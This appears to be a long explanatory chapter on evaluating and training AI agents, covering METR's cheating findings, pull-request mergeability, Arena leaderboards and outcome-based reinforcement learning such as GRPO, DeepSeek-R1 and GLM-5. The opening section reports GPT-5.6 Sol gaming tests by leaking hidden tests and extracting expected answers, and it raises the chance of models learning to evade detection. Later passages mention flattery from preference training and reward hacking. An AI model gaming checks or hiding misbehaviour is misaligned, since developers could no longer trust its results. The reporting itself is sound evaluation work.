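METR (2026) had a harder problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

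The estimate of the model's 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The figures move so far because they depend on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The suite has few very long tasks, so a handful of runs on them can shift the whole curve.

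None of the three treatments is fully satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure gives a fair idea of what a user can rely on, because a developer who asked for a repair doesn't want an agent that looks up the answers. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability to do the task. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

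METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by METR's usual method. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. METR also says that task wording and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

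A lower measured cheating rate in a later model would be good news only if the detection still worked. METR similarly says that if the next models show much less misbehaviour in general, they may have learned to avoid being caught. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, because undetected cheating looks the same as success in the results.

### Code that passes but nobody would merge

An agent may pass a valid test without cheating and still produce work that isn't usable. The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change, known as a pull request, into the main code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this kind of judgement with automated tests. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, including four that had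 passed, and found that none could be merged as it stood.

All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change fit to merge. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job, so the agent's work was useful but left about a third of the effort to a person. These were rough estimates, and the staff weren't the projects' maintainers.

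In a larger study by METR (2026), published in March, four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, so maintainers disagree with each other or change their standards.

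METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the correction, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Many of the objections were about quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. But the maintainers also rejected changes that passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the issue. A developer who saw only the test results would have accepted these changes.

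METR leaves open the possibility that the agents could produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, without the comments and chance to revise that a human contributor would normally get. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. All five models are now old. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time. The gap between acceptance and test scores is much better supported, and it held in all three projects.

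### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work where nobody could write the tests in advance. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about language model personas, and the other was about detecting when data differ from what a model for tables was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as conference submissions. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

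The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did better than that.

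The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but dropped them after weak tests on small or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers repeatedly found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

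A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran and the paper existed would have counted both projects as successes. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so cheating was not the problem. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported the negative results.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's harness on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't seem limited to one model. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

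Such work is even harder to check when evidence is missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that code had been released for 83% of them. The random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

### What expert graders do differently

In all these cases, people who understood the work found failures that an automated check had missed or could not test for. Their judgement differs from the ratings used to train chat models, even though both are human opinions.

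In one RLI project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone who rated the picture in a minute would probably have approved. The evaluators had to open the 3D model in the right software, and they had a professional's finished project to compare it with. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which rated the newest agents far too highly, partly because it had trouble operating the same software.

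The expert also answers a different question than the raters do. Wen and colleagues' raters had to decide within minutes whether an answer was right, and in the comparisons behind most chat models, raters only pick the better of two replies. A maintainer decides whether to take responsibility for code that other people will depend on, so she has a reason to look for faults that a casual reader would never encounter.

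Expert judgement is still noisy. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Experts can also have favourite methods, and a persuasive report can mislead them. More reviewers and blind comparison reduce these problems, but both add to the cost.

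Evaluating agents' work is already slow. Each review of an agent's research paper took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on some 33,000 prompts. If each prompt had taken an expert one working day, the rankings would have taken one person more than 140 years.

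## Whether the models people prefer are also the best at tasks

Votes on chat replies are much cheaper than expert reviews. Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, had collected more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models by August 2026, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). If the models people prefer in chat were also the best at tasks, developers could rank agents by these votes and skip much of the testing. The ranking also matters commercially, since Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

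### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would flatter a model that met weak opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry formula, on a different scale from the one used for reward models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

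R is a model's rating. If A leads B by 100 points, the formula predicts that users will prefer A about 64% of the time. If B also leads C by 100 points, it predicts that users will prefer A to C 76% of the time, even if they have never compared the two directly.

Such predictions are reliable only if the models were given similar prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users, usually without announcing it. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one while the mix of prompts was changing altered the final ranking.

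Software developers are overrepresented among Arena's visitors. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. But many prompts repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that a fifth of about 197,000 single-turn prompts were duplicates. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and a repair agent may have to read more than that in a single file.

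Votes on these prompts can show which model explains a programming error better, but not which one would complete a long repair.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Singh and colleagues mainly object that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

Entering many versions of a model and keeping the best score can raise its rating through luck alone. The researchers entered the same small model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so its standard error was about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, although some of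 that gap may reflect a real difference in what users liked.

Companies also collect users' prompts when they test models on Arena, and can train on them. To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% taken from Arena. They tested each version on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

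Only the data changed in this experiment, so the Arena data caused the gain on Arena-style prompts. That gain didn't carry over to a test of knowledge. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning and included no agent tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed its model too rarely.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second. The standard version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

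The experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and emoticons. When Arena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, which it calls style control, this version fell from second to fifth. So length and formatting explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions' ranks.

Maverick's coding results were respectable but didn't match a second-place rank. Meta claimed only that they were comparable to DeepSeek V3's, an open Chinese model. Artificial Analysis initially gave Maverick 49 points on an index of seven tests that included coding, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind the latest DeepSeek V3 at 53. Meta's announcement gave only the chat rating for the experimental version. A coding score for that version would help show whether tuning it for votes had reduced any of its abilities.

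### General ability and agentic ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

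The first component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave positive weight to tests as different as graduate-level science questions and software repair, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. The second gave positive weight to agent tests, including computer use and simulated office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Its five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

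A high score on the second component means a model is better at agent tasks than its general capability would suggest. The Claude models scored high and GPT-5 scored low, but GPT-5 could still beat an older Claude model on agent tasks because its general capability is higher.

Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that developers have to work on some abilities separately. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and that didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Pleasing people in chat might be another ability that needs its own training. The evidence is weak because the second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the researchers had to estimate many missing scores. They also analysed benchmark scores, not users' votes, so their result doesn't show how chat ratings relate to either component.

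### Chat and agent rankings in 2025 and 2026

The Decoder reported that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Arena in April 2025. Both Claude models were among the five highest scorers on Epoch AI's agentic component. When voting, Arena users evidently gave little weight to whatever made these models good agents.

By October 2026, Anthropic had seven of the top ten places in Arena's text ranking, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second in that ranking and first on Arena's leaderboard for agents. OpenAI had no model in the text top ten, although GPT-6 Astra had tied for first on Artificial Analysis's coding agent index in September. Text and agent rankings are therefore more similar than before for Anthropic's models, but they still differ for OpenAI's.

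The August text and agent rankings also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 18th in text, according to Mehr News, but its net improvement on the agent leaderboard was 10.86%, close to the 12.19% of the leader, Claude Opus 5 (Arena, 2026).

Chat rankings exaggerate these differences. In October, the top text model led the 29th by 48 points, so we would expect users to prefer it only about 57% of the time. A model can fall many places because of a small difference in tone. No published figures compare how closely chat and agent scores correlated in early 2025 and in late 2026, so it is too early to say that the gap has narrowed in general.

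Arena's agent leaderboard uses sessions in which people give agents real work, such as software engineering or financial analysis, rather than the pairwise votes behind its chat rankings. It covered about 1.8 million sessions by August. Arena randomly varies parts of the agent, including the main model and elements of the harness. It then estimates how much each choice improves results, using signals such as task success, recovery from tool errors and users' comments. Randomization matters because users might otherwise give the hardest jobs to the models they trust most. Users' approval can still affect the ranking through their comments, and the result depends on how well Arena can recognise success in users' projects.

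*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on the work of 12 agents that operate computers, and the resulting ranking reversed some standard benchmark results. This could mean that users noticed failures that the benchmarks' scoring scripts missed, or that they favoured agents that only looked competent.

### Why better base models raise both scores

Even a strong correlation between chat ratings and task scores wouldn't show that preference training makes models better agents. Suppose three base models finish 20%, 50% and 80% of a set of tasks and have chat ratings of 1200, 1300 and 1400. Preference training then raises each rating by 50 points but lowers each task score by 5 percentage points. Ratings and task scores are still perfectly correlated, even though the training made every model worse at tasks.

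The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A model from 2019 will lose to a current one on almost any test. Among the top 30 models on Arena, by contrast, small differences in style and random error could hide a real relationship.

### Ten models from the same base

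One experiment removes the differences between base models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of processor time, and chose its own data and training methods. The ratings apply to the ten small models the agents trained, so they don't measure how good GPT-6 Astra or the other agents are at chat.

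The researchers ran each trained model on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare replies without knowing which model had written them. They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA's own assistant:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA assistant's score − base score)

A model's overall progress is its median over 12 benchmarks. The table shows how closely different measures matched the voters' ranking of the ten models.

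| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| WildBench (chat, scored by an AI judge) | 0.95 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The 95% interval for the overall correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and the AIME result is compatible with a moderate positive or negative correlation.

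The model with the best AIME score came eighth in the human ratings. Muse Spark 1.3, the agent that trained it, used long examples of reasoning, which helped with mathematics. But in chat the model sometimes reached its token limit before answering, and voters couldn't see its reasoning.

Six of the ten models had a preference training stage and four had only supervised fine-tuning. The six averaged 1024 in the style-adjusted human ratings and 49% in benchmark progress, compared with 940 and 44% for the other four. Without the model trained by GPT-6 Astra, the best on both measures, the benchmark averages are almost equal, but the rating gap is still 70 points. This fits the idea that preference training raises approval more than ability. However, the agents chose their own methods, and those that added a preference stage may also have differed in skill from the others.

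In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's assistant in the human ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Median benchmark progress rose by only 2 percentage points. Models that gained more in the ratings didn't tend to gain more on the benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19).

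The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points with voters and 4 on the benchmarks, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Another model gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 on the benchmarks, mostly because it stopped putting answers in the format the graders required. An agent with that fault could fail a task by writing a tool command in the wrong format.

Changes within each model are better evidence about training than comparisons between finished models. But Huang and colleagues had no control group of agents that received extra time without the votes, so they can't isolate the effect of the feedback. None of their 20 benchmarks tested the models as agents.

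### Whether votes measure persuasiveness

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how well it performs in long, consequential tasks. This argument is a small part of their case that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but neither claim depends on the other.

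They base the claim about leaderboards on Singh and colleagues, whose evidence is about private testing and unequal access to data. That is a good reason to distrust a company's rank, but it doesn't show that users vote for persuasive errors. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which approval rose but correctness didn't, would have been more relevant, though it has its own problems.

The results from *RSI Arena* support part of the objection. The longer reply won 72% of decisive votes, and controlling for length and formatting reduced the spread of the ten models' ratings from 365 points to 208. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever". But a longer reply can be more useful rather than just more persuasive, since a 61-token answer can leave out what the user needed. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points in the second stage with almost no change in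 length.

Human ratings also tracked scores on GPQA Diamond fairly well. That test checks answers against a key, so persuasive writing can't help, and the correlation would be surprising if votes measured only persuasiveness. The voters may not have recognised the correct answers themselves, because a skilled training agent could make a model both more accurate and more persuasive, but their votes still contained some information about accuracy. The more convincing half of Landgrebe and Smith's objection is that a vote on a chat reply doesn't test long tasks.

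### Knowing what the user wants

An agent can also understand a user's wishes and still fail to carry them out. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ADAPTARENA* on 480 web tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. For example, a user asks how long a journey will take without saying whether she will drive or cycle. The agent has to work out her preference from her browsing history, then find the answer.

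GPT-5-mini scored highest of six models on matching users' preferences, at 29.79%, but completed only 11.67% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro matched preferences slightly less often, at 27.71%, and completed 15.62%. GPT-5-mini's lead in matching preferences is about ten tasks out of 480, which could easily be chance. The same smaller model, GPT-5-nano, read the browsing records for all six, so the score doesn't quite measure how well each model infers preferences. An AI judge then decided whether each agent's actions fitted the user's preference.

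When the researchers told GPT-5-mini the user's preference, it completed 62.92% of the tasks. If it had succeeded at that rate whenever its actions matched the preference, it would have completed about 19% of the tasks in the main test. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing what the user wanted, but it also failed many tasks even when its actions matched the preference. The experiment doesn't test preference training directly, because it involves users' preferences about how to do a task rather than raters' preferences between replies. Better preference data might help an agent choose the right route for the cyclist, but the agent would still have to operate the map.

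## Training on the outcomes of tasks

An agent can practise looking up a journey on a map thousands of times, and a program can check each answer. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn mainly this way. Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton object that preference training rewards "human prejudgement". An expert reads a suggested experiment or health advice and decides whether it is good before anyone has tried it. An agent trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates, so the expert's understanding limits its performance. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. The reward for a language tutor could come from the student's exam results, and the reward for an agent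 that designs materials could come from the material's measured strength.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

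Training on human preferences limits how well an agent can perform, but the limit is higher than the experts' own performance. For example, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task. The limit matters most when a good action looks bad at first, such as a code repair that breaks several tests before it fixes them.

Silver and Sutton still see a role for people in the process. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe does not. Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback uses the same distinction between judging a result and judging a plan.

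### Somebody still chooses the outcome

Many things in the world can be measured, but somebody has to decide which measurements to reward. Silver and Sutton list profit, exam results, energy consumption and "likes" among the possible signals. They accept that an agent that maximized any one of these would make a poor general assistant.

Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to the user. A second neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number as the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If she then said she was unhappy with the results, the developer could use her feedback to adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback would direct a large amount of practice. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another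 and revise them when someone exploits a loophole, and they concede that the approach doesn't guarantee a good result.

This makes training depend on approval again at the top level, because the user's satisfaction determines what the agent practises. Whether that is a problem depends on what the user knows when she judges the result. ChatGPT's users had read the replies they rated with the thumbs buttons, so their ratings arguably reflected real experience, but those ratings still seem to have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. Readers notice immediately that a reply is pleasant, while the effects of bad advice may take weeks to appear.

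The developer with the faulty program makes a similar choice when she rewards an agent for passing her tests. Unless she also checks that the agent reported truthfully and stayed within her instructions, the training gives it no incentive to do either.

### How the training works

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the agent can act and an automated check of the result. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the environment is a copy of the program with its files and tools, and the check is a set of tests. The agent attempts the same repair several times, each time in a fresh copy. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its tokens partly at random. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

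A widely used way of learning from these rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and two pass.

Mean = 2/8 = 0.25

Standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433

Advantage of a passing attempt = (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73

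Advantage of a failing attempt = (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The algorithm then makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The developer repeats this over many tasks, with the updated agent making the next round of attempts.

The size of the adjustment depends on how unusual the result was:

| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
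| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none failed |

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups, and the developer pays for those runs without any benefit. *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, reports that many developers therefore test the starting model on each task beforehand and keep only the tasks it solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

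The older algorithm behind InstructGPT trains a second network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. It usually also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. In the reasoning stage of *GLM-5*, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, the upper limit is a factor of 1.28. If a token in a successful answer had a probability of 10%, raising it beyond 12.8% in one update would not improve the training objective further.

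Many developers have dropped the KL penalty used in RLHF. Unlike a reward model, a test suite is as reliable on unfamiliar repairs as on familiar ones, so developers can let the model move further from its starting point. They can also train for much longer than the few hundred or few thousand steps that Karpathy described for RLHF.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known model trained heavily in this way, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the method in detail. In their first experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers took a pre-trained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it only for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic and for keeping to a simple format. They didn't reward any particular way of reasoning.

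In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. This produced about 5.3 million answers, far more than raters could have read. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although this training included no examples of either.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, Guo and colleagues therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Here are the scores after each stage:

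| Stage | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | ArenaHard (chat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero (separate experiment) | 77.9 | 43.2 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning on readable reasoning | 59.0 | 39.6 | 77.0 |
| Outcome-based training | 74.0 | 44.6 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on a broad mixture | 78.1 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| Outcome and preference rewards together | 79.8 | 49.2 | 92.3 |

Outcome-based training raised the mathematics score by 15 points, while the chat score fell by about 4. The last stage raised the chat score by almost 17 points and the mathematics score by less than 2. In this model, problem-solving and chat therefore improved largely in separate stages of training. The software repair score rose by 5 points in the outcome-based stage and by 3.6 in the last stage, but the last stage mixed different rewards, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

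The preferences in the last stage came from an AI, DeepSeek's previous model, which compared pairs of replies. The researchers trained a reward model on 66,000 of these judgements. They used it only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on it could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, they didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

R1 was a weak agent. It couldn't use tools such as search engines, and it improved little on its predecessor in software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run. They expected both problems to be fairly easy to fix, and judging by the agents of 2026, they were largely right.

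### A recipe for agents

*GLM-5* shows how much must be built before an agent can practise at scale. The developers collected real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, along with the code change that resolved each one. Software then installed each project, determined how to run its tests, and identified which tests the change had fixed and which had to keep passing. This produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages.

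There were too few real tasks for work in a terminal, where an agent operates a computer by typing commands, so the developers had AI models invent more. One model drafted tasks, an agent built each one with its own tests, and another agent checked that the tests matched the instructions and left no obvious shortcuts. This added several thousand environments. In a separate method, an agent turned a technical web page into a task, ran a validation program on it, and revised the task until it passed.

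For web research, the developers generated questions that required several searches. They discarded any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, and any that an early search agent could solve in a few steps. Another agent then looked for alternative answers and rejected questions with more than one correct answer. Ambiguous questions would be especially harmful in training because some correct answers would be marked wrong.

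GLM-5 scored higher than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on agent tests:

| Test | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal work) | 41.0% | 56.2% |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 23.8% | 39.2% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87.4% | 89.7% |

These gains can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because GLM-5 also had a new base model and more agent data in its earlier training. The harness contributed too. GLM-5's score on BrowseComp rose from 55.3% to 62.0% when the harness hid all but the five most recent tool results.

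After the agent training, the developers trained the model to reply more naturally and empathetically, using both rules and learned reward models. They also used examples by human experts, because models trained only on other models' output tend to become wordy and formulaic. They treated accuracy and following instructions as prerequisites for this stage, since a polished reply with errors can mislead the user.

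### Preparing a model to practise

Outcome-based training has nothing to reinforce if the agent never succeeds. If an agent repairs a program once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If demonstrations raise its success rate to 10%, about 57% of groups will. So demonstrations can be very useful even if the agent still fails most of the time.

Between general pre-training and fine-tuning, *GLM-5* trained its model on material closer to agent work. This included synthetic agent trajectories and about 10 million pairs of software issues and proposed changes, which came to about 160 billion tokens together with the relevant files. *GLM-5* also extended the amount of text the model could handle at once to about 200,000 tokens, so that a long run would fit.

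During supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from complete agent runs, including some with mistakes. The developers left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the training objective. The model therefore learned to predict the correction that followed a bad edit without learning to make the edit, whereas expert demonstrations rarely teach a model to correct mistakes.

Guo and colleagues skipped such examples in R1-Zero, suspecting that human solutions would restrict the model's exploration, partly because people tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that led to the answer. Their results give this some support, since the model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples scored 59.0% on AIME and R1-Zero scored 77.9%. But only R1-Zero had been through reinforcement learning at that point, so the comparison doesn't show that the examples did any harm. After its own reinforcement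 learning, the fine-tuned model reached 74.0%.

R1-Zero also already had some ability before this training. Its base model could answer 15.6% of the questions, and its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The RLHF Book cites several reports that this kind of training only became practical with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before practice helps.

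### New abilities or more dependable ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. The RLHF Book leans towards the second view and describes the training as turning behaviours that work occasionally in the base model into robust ones. This is plausible because the algorithm can only reinforce attempts that the model has made.

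Silver and Sutton are much more optimistic. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games, and found strategies that changed how experts play. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge, but AlphaZero could play enormous numbers of games in a perfect simulator. A language model that practises software repair gets far fewer attempts, and each one takes more resources.

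R1-Zero fits either view. Guo and colleagues describe its reasoning strategies as emerging during training, but also conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. The starting score of 15.6% is an average. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each question, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training would mostly have made it more consistent. If it always solved the same sixth of the questions and never the rest, training must have added something. Telling these cases apart would require the base model's results on each question over many attempts.

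The two views may also be less opposed than they look. Suppose an agent must find the cause of a fault and then write a fix. It finds the cause 2% of the time and, once it knows the cause, writes a working fix 5% of the time. It therefore completes the repair once in a thousand attempts, too rarely to learn from. If practice on easier tasks raises its success at finding causes to 80%, it will complete the repair 4% of the time, and about 28% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, so it can now learn from practising the repair itself. Each such step makes an existing behaviour more dependable, but after enough of them the agent may be able to do things that the base model would never have done in any realistic number of attempts.

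A developer who wants her program repaired will find an agent that succeeds nine times in ten far more useful than one that succeeds once in a thousand, whatever the explanation. The dispute matters more for predicting how much the training can improve agents. If the training only makes existing abilities dependable, progress will stall once the agent reliably does what its base model could do occasionally, and further gains will have to come from better pre-training.

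### One reward for a long run

Outcome-based training has the same credit assignment problem as training on preferences between whole runs, and longer tasks make it worse because they leave fewer successes to learn from. An agent that has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't undo its mistakes will finish a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time, so around 95% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success.

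Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, add rewards for intermediate progress. Their agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as finding the cause, making the repair and verifying it. A language model translates the plan into formal conditions for each stage, and a mixture of programs and AI judgements then decides whether the agent met them. The reward for the steps in a stage is:

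reward = outcome + weight × stage result

The outcome and the stage result are each +1 or −1. The stage result is multiplied by 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones, then added to the outcome. A completed stage earns 1.5 in a successful run and −0.8 in a failed run, while an uncompleted stage earns 0.5 in a successful run and −1.2 in a failed run. The researchers add the stage results only in groups where every run fails or at least 75% pass, because the outcome alone gives a weak or unstable signal in those groups.

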